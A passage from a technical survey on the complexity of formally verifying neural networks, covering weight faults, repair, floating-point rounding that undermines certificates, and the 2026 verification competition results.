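The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the ranges are narrow, as they would be for well-made hardware. In the example, we can restrict p_a to values between 1.41 and 1.42, and p_b and q to values between 0.70 and 0.71, and the network still has to produce √2 exactly. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth proved in *Framework for ∃ℝ-Completeness of Two-Dimensional Packing Problems* (2020) that ETR-INV stays ∃ℝ-complete when each variable has its own very short range. Wurm uses this version, so the fault question remains ∃ℝ-complete if no weight can deviate by more than P^(−c), where P is the number of stored weights and c is any fixed positive number. For 1,000 weights and c = 2, this limit is one millionth.

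Exact weights can also magnify a small deviation. For example, identity neurons can compute 750·(p − 1) + 1.25, which lies between ½ and 2 if p lies between 0.999 and 1.001. So even exponentially narrow ranges don't make the problem easier if the network may also contain very large exact weights. All the exact weights in Wurm's own construction, however, are 1.

### Why the usual encoding fails

When the weights are uncertain, a neuron can multiply an unknown weight by an unknown value, as in training, so identity neurons are enough for ∃R-hardness.

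Many exact verifiers translate a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron, a 0-or-1 variable records whether it is on. If the weights are added as variables to certify the network against faults, the constraints contain products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. No polynomial-time translation of the fault question into mixed-integer linear programs exists unless ∃R = NP, because the question is ∃R-complete and deciding whether such a program has a solution is in NP.

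Wurm concludes that exact verifiers of the current kind cannot handle analog hardware, where all the weights are uncertain at once. This conclusion is too broad, because the proof depends on a weight that the network uses twice.

### Weights that appear on only one edge

Wurm left open how hard the fault question is when every stored weight belongs to a single edge. It is then in NP. Suppose that an edge starts at a neuron with output y and that its weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If y is not negative, the product t = w·y can take exactly the values with

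0.9·y ≤ t ≤ 1.1·y.

These conditions are linear in t and y, so a verifier can use the product t as a variable in place of the weight. Every t in this range corresponds to a permitted weight, t/y, and if y = 0, any permitted weight works. For negative y, the two bounds swap. A certificate for the fault question therefore consists of the activation pattern and the signs of the inputs and identity neurons, and a linear program can check it. For a fully connected ReLU network whose weights vary independently, a mixed-integer linear program can answer the fault question exactly.

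In the reduction this method would give wrong answers, because q determines two products. If we treated the products separately, q could be ½ on the edge to m and 1 on the edge to o, so the weights a = 2 and b = 1 would seem to satisfy every condition even though a·b is 2.

For ReLU networks with such single-edge weights, the fault question is NP-complete, since known weights are a special case. It is also NP-complete for identity networks. A single layer of identity neurons with required outputs is a system of linear equations, and if the weights are uncertain, we know its coefficients only within ranges. According to *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016), deciding whether some choice of coefficients makes such a system solvable is NP-complete, with the signs of the unknowns as the certificate. If the unknowns can't be negative, the problem is in P.

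The same argument repairs a proof of membership in NP from *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024). A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank's network would have accepted the application with a better credit rating. The bank may retrain the network before the applicant returns, so the question is whether some network with slightly different weights would reject the improved application. The input is known, and only the weights vary. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by encoding the truth values of a logical formula in the weights. To show that it is in NP, they guess the weights without bounding the number of digits, which is the same gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the work of Katz and colleagues. For ReLU networks, the linear program closes the gap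 because it has a solution made of short fractions, so the weights t/y are short too.

Training remains ∃R-complete even if each weight is used on only one edge, because the same weights have to fit several data points. A specification that compares a network's outputs on two inputs can cause the same difficulty. For example, if v_a = p_a·x₁ + x₂ and m = q·v_a, then the input (1, 0) gives m = q·p_a and the input (0, 1) gives m = q, which are the two values the reduction needs.

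### A single faulty weight, and identity networks

Wurm also left open the case in which only one weight is uncertain, but suspected that it is not ∃R-hard. The method above resolves this case if the weight belongs to a single edge. For an identity network, it solves only two linear programs, one for each sign of y, so the problem is in P. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete.

Suppose instead that the network uses the uncertain weight w on many edges, as in a convolutional layer, and that the inputs lie within fixed bounds. The certificate then lists the activation pattern and the inequalities that hold with equality at a corner of the resulting region. Solving these equations expresses every neuron's output as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in w of moderate degree. We can then decide in polynomial time whether some w in its range satisfies the resulting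 list of polynomial inequalities in w. The same argument works for any fixed number of uncertain weights, because Renegar's algorithm for ETR runs in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed. The fault question is therefore in NP in all these cases, so unless NP = ∃R, it can be ∃R-hard only if the number of uncertain weights grows with the network.

| Uncertain weights | Fault question, identity neurons | Fault question, ReLU neurons |
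|---|---|---|
| None | in P | NP-complete |
| One, on a single edge | in P | NP-complete |
| A fixed number, on any number of edges | in NP | NP-complete |
| Any number, each on a single edge | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any number, some on two edges | ∃R-complete | ∃R-complete |

The safety question for identity networks was another open case. Wurm's proof for ReLU uses absolute values, which identity neurons can't compute. But if a network may use the same weight on several successive edges, it can compute squares of weights instead. A path whose edges have the weights a, b, a and b multiplies its input by a²b². Adding up a few such paths gives

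F = (a·b − 1)² + (b + b − a)² = a²b² + a² + 4b² − 6ab + 1.

F is never negative and is zero only where both constraints hold. Every ETR-INV instance has a polynomial of this kind with short paths, so deciding whether an identity network's output is positive for all weights in their ranges is ∀R-complete. This construction uses some weights on more than two edges, whereas Wurm's proof for ReLU uses each weight on at most two.

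### Repairing a network

If a network fails verification, its developers may try to fix it by changing a few weights. Wurm's repair problem asks whether changing at most k stored weights, within given limits, can make the network safe on all allowed inputs:

∃θ ∈ W ∀x: if In(x), then Good(N_θ(x)).

The new weights have to work for every input, so replacing products with linear bounds no longer helps. Suppose that N(x) = w·x has to lie between 3 and 4 for all x between 1 and 2. Each x has a suitable weight, but no single weight works for every x, because x = 1 requires w to be at least 3 and x = 2 requires it to be at most 2.

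If the new weights come from a finite grid, a repair has a short description, and checking it is an ordinary safety verification problem. Repair is therefore in Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A tool that tried every way of changing exactly three of 100,000 8-bit weights would have to run a full verification on each of about 2.8·10²¹ candidates. If the weights can be any real numbers in their ranges, the problem is in ∃∀R, which is one level above ∃R and contains the problems that reduce to sentences about real numbers of the form "there exist … such that for all …". Wurm conjectures that each version of repair is complete for its class but proves only these upper bounds.

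Repair tools often search over continuous weights and round the result. Wurm points out that rounding changes the problem. As with training, a solution may need a weight of exactly √2, which no grid of fractions contains.

### Certifying against weight changes in practice

Bit flips are easier to handle exactly than continuous ranges, because each weight can take only finitely many values. A single flip in an 8-bit weight gives eight possibilities. With a 0-or-1 variable for each possibility, a mixed-integer linear program can express the product of the weight and a neuron's output exactly. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier on this idea for attacks that change one weight or bias. It first bounds the outputs as the weight ranges over an interval containing all the flipped values, and splits the interval if the bounds are too loose. It uses the exact program only for the weights that this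 step cannot prove safe. For 8-bit networks that recognise handwritten digits, the bounding step took about 15 GPU hours, compared with 488 for checking every flip separately.

The verifier also examined 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, using properties that held without any flips. Of 165 tasks, it found a successful attack in 133, proved that none existed in 14 and ran out of time in 18. Zhang and colleagues call the verification problem NP-complete. In this report's terms, finding a successful attack is NP-complete and proving that none exists is co-NP-complete. The verifier handled some ReLU networks with about 130,000 parameters, but an attack on two parameters at once would leave 8.4 billion pairs to consider.

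Methods for continuous weight ranges are usually sound but incomplete. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) computes an interval that contains every possible output when the inputs, weights and biases all lie in given ranges. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) uses networks with a range for each weight to certify that an explanation stays valid under small changes to the model. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how far weight changes can shift the gap between two classes' scores in a classifier.

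Treating each weight separately can be too pessimistic for analog chips, because one manufacturing variation affects many weights together. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) describe every weight in their circuit as a polynomial of degree 3 in two physical parameters, plus a small term for everything else. Their verifier encloses the possible outputs in sets with curved boundaries, called polynomial zonotopes. On one example from a flower classification task, these sets were tight enough to prove the correct class, while sets with flat sides were not. The circuit has only three uncertain quantities, so the exact fault question for its ReLU networks is in NP, however many weights those quantities affect.

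For a small convolutional network that classifies digits, simulating 1,000 variants of the circuit took more than 23 hours per input, while the verifier took 3.4 seconds. Without variation, the network classified 93% of the test images correctly. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could certify 81% if the physical parameters stayed within one standard deviation of their normal values, 64% within two and 28% within three. Because the method is incomplete, some of this decline may come from loose bounds rather than actual errors. The certificates also depend on how well the fitted polynomials describe the circuit. Even with a range of three standard deviations, an average of 0.5% to 2.2% of the simulated outputs fell outside the computed sets, depending on the network.

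Random testing is simpler and works for any architecture. If 1,000 random combinations of weights all pass a test, then with 99% confidence at least 99.5% of all combinations would pass. Marzari and colleagues use sampling to get this kind of probabilistic guarantee for counterfactual explanations. But sampling does not rule out rare failures, and it would almost surely miss the single unsafe combination in the √2 example. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) found larger errors than random testing did in a simulated device that computes with waves.

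Other approaches reduce the effect of faults without certifying anything. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks to tolerate the errors that occur when weights are written to analog memory, which improved accuracy in simulations of two kinds of device. *SANAI* (2026) protects stored weights with error-correcting codes. In an image classifier, 1% of the weights caused most of the damage from bit flips, and protecting more than the layers containing those weights brought no further gain.

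## Does the classification hold for networks run in finite precision?

The classification mostly does not hold in finite precision. A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, so a counterexample for the network it runs is a short string, whatever the activation function. With a fixed number format, reachability is NP-complete for identity, ReLU, squaring and sigmoid neurons. But a property proved for the exact network can be false for the one the computer runs.

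### Rounding, overflow and the order of addition

Small devices often use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. With 8 bits, four of them after the point, the available numbers are the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. The product 0.3125 · 0.3125 is about 0.098, which rounds to 0.125. The sum 7 + 3 overflows, meaning that it is too large for the format. Depending on the hardware, the result is then either capped at the largest available number, 7.9375, or wrapped around to −6.

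Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. In float32, the most common format for neural networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits and an 8-bit exponent. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore grow with the numbers. Near 1 they are about a ten-millionth, but above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) they are 2. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,

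(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In the first line, 16,777,217 is not a float32 number and rounds to 16,777,216. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and software libraries choose the order of addition for speed, so the same network file can give different outputs on different machines.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives two float32 inputs for which the computed value does. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994. The second denominator, 16.00000286, rounds up to about 16.0000038, which makes the quotient too small.

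### Finitely many inputs

There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible digit images with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels. A program could in principle run the network on all of them, so exact verification is always decidable, even for the sigmoid. The specification only has to identify which program runs, including the order of its additions.

∃R is not the right class for networks run in finite precision, because it concerns real solutions. For example, a squaring neuron outputs exactly 2 on the real input √2, but no float32 input produces that output. The nearest float32 numbers below and above √2 give about 1.9999999 and 2.0000002 after rounding.

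In finite precision, the input itself is a short certificate because the number format limits its digits. This avoids the gap in Katz and colleagues' proof. A checker can run the network on the input and check the output in polynomial time for any activation function with a fast program. If the weights are uncertain too, the certificate can list them, so the fault question is also in NP.

Finite precision makes some problems harder, however. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the specification requires each to lie between 0 and 1. Every input is then 0 or 1, and the clause "p or not q or r" becomes the linear condition p − q + r ≥ 0. Reachability is therefore NP-hard even for identity neurons. (Robustness of an identity network within a box stays easy if nothing rounds or overflows, because each input can be set to its worst value separately.)

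| Neurons | Reachability over the reals | Reachability in a fixed-point format of fixed width |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | in P | NP-complete |
| ReLU | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Squaring | ∃R-complete | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid | ∃R-hard, decidability open | NP-complete |

### When the format is part of the question

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, classify the problem for ReLU networks in more detail. They distinguish three kinds of network:

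- A rational network has fractions as weights and computes exactly.
- A quantised network has weights that are already in a finite format, and it computes in that format.
- A dynamically quantised network comes with fractions as weights, and the instance names a format. The computer rounds the weights to this format and then runs the network in it.

The last two differ in how long the numbers can be relative to the instance. In a quantised network, every weight takes up the full width of the format, so the instance is at least as long as one number, as if the width were given in unary. For a dynamically quantised network, the width is given in binary. Twenty binary digits can specify a million-bit format, so the numbers can be exponentially longer than the instance.

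Alsmann and colleagues also compare linear specifications, which are the usual lists of inequalities, with bit-vector specifications, which treat numbers as strings of bits and combine them bit by bit using "and", "or" and "not". Bit-vector specifications can state, for example, that the last bit of a whole-number output is 0, which means the output is even.

| Network and format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
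|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | – |
| Quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the version of NP in which certificates and checks may be exponentially long.

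### Where the PSPACE-hardness comes from

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved the hardness result earlier, in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. They used a reduction from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding logical sentences with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists".

The reduction uses a separate bit position for every combination of values of the "for all" variables. For example, in the sentence "for every x there is a y that differs from x", the variable x becomes the constant 01, because x is 0 in the first position and 1 in the second. The variable y becomes an unknown two-bit number, which the specification requires to be the bitwise opposite of 01. The solution is 10, so y is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1.

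If the sentence is instead "there is a y that differs from every x", y cannot depend on x, so the network has to make both bits of y equal. It can do this by multiplying a one-bit input by 3, which is 11 in binary. Then y can only be 00 or 11, and the specification fails, which is correct because the sentence is false. With k "for all" variables the numbers need 2ᵏ bits, but the instance only has to include that width, which takes k + 1 binary digits to write.

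Readers have often taken this result to mean that quantisation makes verification harder. Henzinger and colleagues encouraged that reading when they concluded that the additional hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks", since deciding whether a bit-vector formula has a solution is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the additional hardness to the richer specification language, because the problem stays NP-complete with linear specifications.

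The paper's table shows that bit-vector specifications are not enough for the hardness result either, since verifying quantised networks against them is also NP-complete. The proof also needs numbers exponentially longer than the instance. It needs the network to force two bit positions to agree, because a bitwise formula treats each position separately. The result does not make verification harder on ordinary hardware, where a 32-bit number has room for only five universally quantified variables.

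Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point formats and for floating-point formats whose exponent has a constant width. Whether it is PSPACE-complete for floating-point formats in general is open. Their abstract claims only upper bounds, while Wurm cites them for PSPACE-completeness without mentioning any restriction.

The proof builds an automaton that reads all the inputs and outputs together, one bit position at a time, starting from the last bit. It guesses the activation pattern at the start and then stores only the carries, the rounding and its current position. Like adding long numbers by hand, this takes little memory however long the numbers are. The automaton has exponentially many states, but each has a short description, so polynomial memory is enough to decide whether any path leads to an accepting state.

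Floating-point addition breaks this method because the computer must first align the two numbers. If their exponents differ by 1,000, it shifts one number by 1,000 places, and the automaton has to store the digits in between. With an 8-bit exponent, the shift is at most 255 places. If the exponent's width is part of the instance, the shift can be far too long for the automaton to store those digits.

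The proof behind the linear column of the table has a gap. To show that verifying dynamically quantised networks is in NP, Alsmann and colleagues assume that rounding the weights takes polynomial time and argue that a short input always suffices. But if the specification requires x = 1/3 in a fixed-point format with a million binary digits after the point, the only solution after rounding is 0.010101…, which has a million digits, while the instance has a few dozen symbols. A certificate could describe this number as "1/3, rounded", but the proof does not show that every solvable instance has a solution with such a short description. For fixed-point formats the problem is still in PSPACE because, as Henzinger and colleagues explain, extra output neurons can turn linear conditions into bit-vector ones. The gap disappears if the format's bit width is no larger than the length of the instance.

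### Real-number proofs that fail on deployed networks

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact and ignore rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases where rounding matters. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and verified them with MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming.

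The attack starts by darkening a test image until MIPVerify only just reports that the network is robust around it. Ideally, making the image darker by another ten-millionth would change the result. MIPVerify then finds the image within the permitted distance that is closest to being misclassified. The attack randomly changes that image's pixels by up to 2·10⁻⁷ each, about the size of float32 rounding errors, to try to push it across the decision boundary.

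Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions in the machine-learning library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled it out. The result depended strongly on the implementation. They found such images in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but introduces more rounding error, and in 8 of the 64 that used matrix multiplication on the same graphics card.

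Incomplete verifiers are harder to fool in this way because their loose bounds leave a margin. CROWN, one such verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool it by designing the network. They gave one class a constant score of 10⁻⁷ and took the other's score from a neuron that stays off in exact arithmetic but that rounding errors can switch on. They also reject the simple remedy of verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because someone who controls the weights can make the errors larger than any margin chosen in advance.

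*No Soundness in the Real World*, from June 2025, attacked verifiers through the machine that runs the network instead of through the inputs. It built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of addition or a particular precision. For example, a network can use the result of the three-number sum above, 0 or 1, as a switch. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable, including ones that control their own rounding. Such a verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so they always enclose the exact output. For the three-number sum, the bounds can be close to 1 and enclose the exact output of 1, but a machine that adds in the other order outputs 0.

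Even a verifier that never rounds can therefore issue false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose developers proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. It computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can shrink as the input moves. If the gap at an image is larger than L·ε, no input within Euclidean distance ε can change the label. The limit is usually higher than necessary, which may leave room for rounding errors.

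Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the networks used to evaluate that certifier. For naturally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual distances, such as 0.3 for digits. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This barely changes the exact network and leaves L unchanged. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so cancelling the large values leaves large rounding errors.

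The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray showed that 24 of these certificates were false by finding, for each, another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of that network's certificates. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

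### Verifying the program that runs

One solution is to bound the rounding error and add that bound to the required margin. Murray's certifier requires the gap between the scores to exceed L·ε plus a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within distance ε. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier rejected all the false certificates from the experiments and approved no certificates for the altered networks. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program is unverified Python code.

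The reduction in certified accuracy from using finite precision depends on the task. For digits, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the certifier approved fell from 95.40% in exact arithmetic to 95.17% in float32. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the rounding errors against a more precise run of the network raised it to 27.52%. In float16, which has only 11 significant binary digits, the certifier approved no images. The main alternative is GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, which is also sound but incomplete. Its float32 version reached 90.46% for digits but at most 0.02% on the other four image networks in the comparison.

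These guarantees apply only if the network runs as the analysis assumes. Murray's analysis covers any order of ordinary additions, but not special hardware routines that round differently. Jia and Rinard likewise point out that switching to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format can invalidate a bound that was correct for the original program.

Another approach is to translate the network into C code and use a verifier for ordinary software, which reasons about every bit. The eight tools tested in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* solved 11% of the tasks on average. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371 out of 912, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The average success rate was 42% for single layers but below 10% for every group of complete networks.

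The translation into C changed some answers. Real-number verifiers had refuted 208 properties with counterexamples, but for two of these properties, none of the listed counterexamples still worked in the C code. Progress on the tools has also been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 without an error.

Whole-number arithmetic removes much of the difficulty. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to coarse grids, so that rounding to the nearest grid point removes every small error and all implementations agree. Quantised networks work with whole numbers up to a scale factor, and the order of addition makes no difference as long as nothing overflows. But if an 8-bit sum is capped at 127, 100 + 100 − 100 is 27 in one order and 100 in another. Hardware therefore usually adds in 32 bits and reduces the result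 to 8 bits afterwards.

Rounding turns each ReLU into a staircase with very many flat steps, so the usual method of fixing each neuron as on or off no longer leaves a linear program. Henzinger and colleagues instead translate the network into logical formulas about bits. They tested this on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. For the smallest changes to the image, their method settled all 99 cases, compared with 92 for the best earlier version. For changes four times as large, it settled 54 cases, while the earlier version settled one. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, instead uses mixed-integer programs, with integer variables that reproduce the rounding exactly.

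## How far do exact verifiers get in practice, and what does a tolerance buy?

In the 2026 verification competition, the best tool settled 94% of the instances in the main track, including some on networks with tens of millions of parameters. All known exact methods for ReLU networks still take exponential time in the worst case. The tools succeed when they can rule out most activation patterns without checking each one.

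### Three ways to search the patterns

Take the tent-shaped network again,

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and ask whether its output can reach 1.5. The first neuron, a, is always on in this range, so only the second neuron, b = ReLU(x − 1), is in doubt.

Reluplex, a solver Katz and colleagues published in 2017, first treats each neuron's sum and output as separate unknowns. It uses the simplex method to satisfy the linear conditions, and here it might propose x = 1.5 and b = 0, which gives an output of 1.5. But x = 1.5 requires b = 0.5, and correcting b lowers the output to 0.5. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits the neuron into an on case and an off case. Later solvers also record impossible combinations, as SAT solvers do, so that they don't try them again. For example, a can be off only if x ≤ 0 and b can be on only if x ≥ 1, so a can't be off while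 b is on.

Mixed-integer programming adds a variable d that is 1 if b is on and 0 if it is off. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 1, b ≤ d, b ≤ x − d.

The inequalities force b = 0 when d = 0 and b = x − 1 when d = 1. General optimisation software then searches over the values of d. It usually starts by allowing d to take fractional values, and the last two inequalities then add up to b ≤ x/2. The line b = x/2 joins the two ends of the neuron's graph.

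The fastest tools work with such lines directly. ReLU(z) is at least αz for every α between 0 and 1, so with α = ½ we get b ≥ (x − 1)/2 and

N(x) = x − 2b ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

This single step proves N(x) ≤ 1, which interval arithmetic could not, because the line preserves b's dependence on x. In a deep network, the tool substitutes lines like this layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and adjusts the values of α by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

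Sometimes no choice of lines is good enough. Consider

M(x) = ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and the claim M(x) ≤ 0.6. Now both neurons are in doubt. The first is at most 0.75x and the second at least α(x − 1), and the best choice, α = 0.375, gives only M(x) ≤ 0.75. The tool therefore splits the second neuron.

| Second neuron | Inputs | M(x) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
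| off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | ReLU(x − ½) | 0.5 |
| on | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | (x − ½) − 2(x − 1) = 1.5 − x | 0.5 |

Both cases stay below 0.6, so the claim holds. This alternation of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. In the worst case it splits every undecided neuron, which leaves only linear functions. The method is therefore exact for ReLU networks, apart from floating-point errors. Each neuron that the bounds prove to be always on or always off halves the number of patterns left to consider.

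### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026, the competition grew to eleven teams and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances. The time limit ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network, and most teams chose a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card.

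The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with linear bounds and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 instances, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

| Benchmark | Activations | Parameters | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | ReLU | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | ReLU | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
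| VGG16 image classifier | ReLU | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | ReLU | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Distorted handwritten digits | ReLU, sigmoid | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 of 72 |
| Power grid control | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | softmax and others | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | sign function | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 |

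The overall share of 94% describes this set of benchmarks, not networks in general. Almost a third of the instances come from text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the winning team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. A deliberately simple tool that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds without splitting settled 1,551 instances, but got 14 others wrong.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances with no errors. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote it over two months under the direction of two researchers.

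The 3SAT benchmark uses networks much like those in the NP-hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 instances. The formulas were random and had at most 100 variables, a size SAT solvers also handle easily, so the tools' success does not conflict with the hardness result.

Verifiers handled curved activations better than the theory might suggest. For a sigmoid neuron, a tool can split the range of the neuron's input sum into pieces and enclose the curve between lines on each piece. Six tools settled every instance of the digit benchmark this way. The method needs a gap between the true output and the threshold, which these instances evidently had.

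The vision transformers were harder to verify, even though they have only two or three layers and use a simpler normalisation step than most transformers. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 properties as proved. But the designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can't reliably detect false reports of success, and Ladner and colleagues count ten incorrect results by ACT elsewhere. On the traffic sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

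### Why parameter counts mislead

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its specifications let only one pixel change, so few neurons could be either active or inactive. Another benchmark contains two-level lattice networks, which compute the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions and then the maximum of those minimums. These networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 instances.

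*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* explains why such networks are manageable. The network is linear wherever the order of the linear functions' values stays the same. That order changes only where two of the functions are equal, which with two inputs happens along a line. The benchmark's largest networks use 64 linear functions, so there are 2,016 such lines and at most about two million regions. As with a single hidden layer, the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs.

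Today's large models are far beyond the competition's networks in both respects. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the benchmark.

### Allowing a tolerance

A verifier that may be slightly pessimistic can handle activation functions for which no exact method is known. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, define the relaxed problem for any chosen δ > 0. In terms of verification, the procedure must give one of two answers:

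- safe: no allowed input reaches the unsafe region,
- unsafe after loosening: some allowed input reaches it once every constraint is loosened by δ.

Loosening turns f(x) = 0 into |f(x)| ≤ δ, and N(x) ≥ t into N(x) ≥ t − δ. A "safe" verdict involves no tolerance, so it is as strong as one from an exact verifier.

A procedure that always gives a correct answer of this kind exists for every function that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy, as long as the variables stay within fixed bounds. Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove this in their companion paper, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012). Their procedure covers the box of inputs with a grid fine enough that the function changes by less than δ/4 between any input and a nearby grid point, then computes the function at each grid point to within δ/8.

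For example, a grid can settle the earlier question of whether N(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) reaches 0.2, here for x between 0 and 2. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so N changes by at most ¾ of the change in x. With δ = 0.04, a grid with spacing 0.02 has 101 points, and every input is within 0.01 of a grid point. The largest value on the grid is about 0.150. Adding 0.005 for inexact evaluation and 0.0075 for inputs between grid points gives less than 0.163, which is below 0.2, so the network is safe.

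With ten inputs, the same spacing would require about 10²⁰ points. Practical programs such as dReal discard whole boxes instead. If x = y², x lies between 1 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4, then interval arithmetic rules out every y above 2 in one step. The program splits what remains and repeats the process until no box is left or it finds one small enough to justify the answer "unsafe after loosening".

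Ivanov and colleagues show by a different route that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable with a tolerance. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so they replace each layer with a system of differential equations, for which verification tools already exist. This also lets them verify a network together with the machine it controls. In their tests, the running time grew linearly with the number of layers, while that of a mixed-integer approach grew exponentially.

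### What happens to the complexity classes

Allowing a tolerance makes the problem NP-complete, even for formulas with e^x and sine, according to Gao and colleagues. A grid point is a short certificate that the network is unsafe after loosening, whatever the function's shape. The theorem limits how deeply functions may be nested, but the result also holds for sigmoid networks of any depth. Each layer magnifies a small change in the input by at most a factor that depends on the weights, so an input with polynomially many digits is always accurate enough.

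The same reasoning applies to squaring neurons if the number of layers is fixed and the inputs are bounded. Exact reachability for these networks is ∃R-complete, so the tolerance removes the difference in complexity between polynomial and ReLU activations. The reasoning fails if the number of layers is unlimited, because repeated squaring can magnify a tiny change enormously.

A tolerance also helps with properties that have several quantifier blocks. Under similar conditions, the relaxed version of a sentence with k blocks is in the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy. With a tolerance, repairing a network with real-valued weights would therefore be in Σ₂ᴾ instead of ∃∀R.

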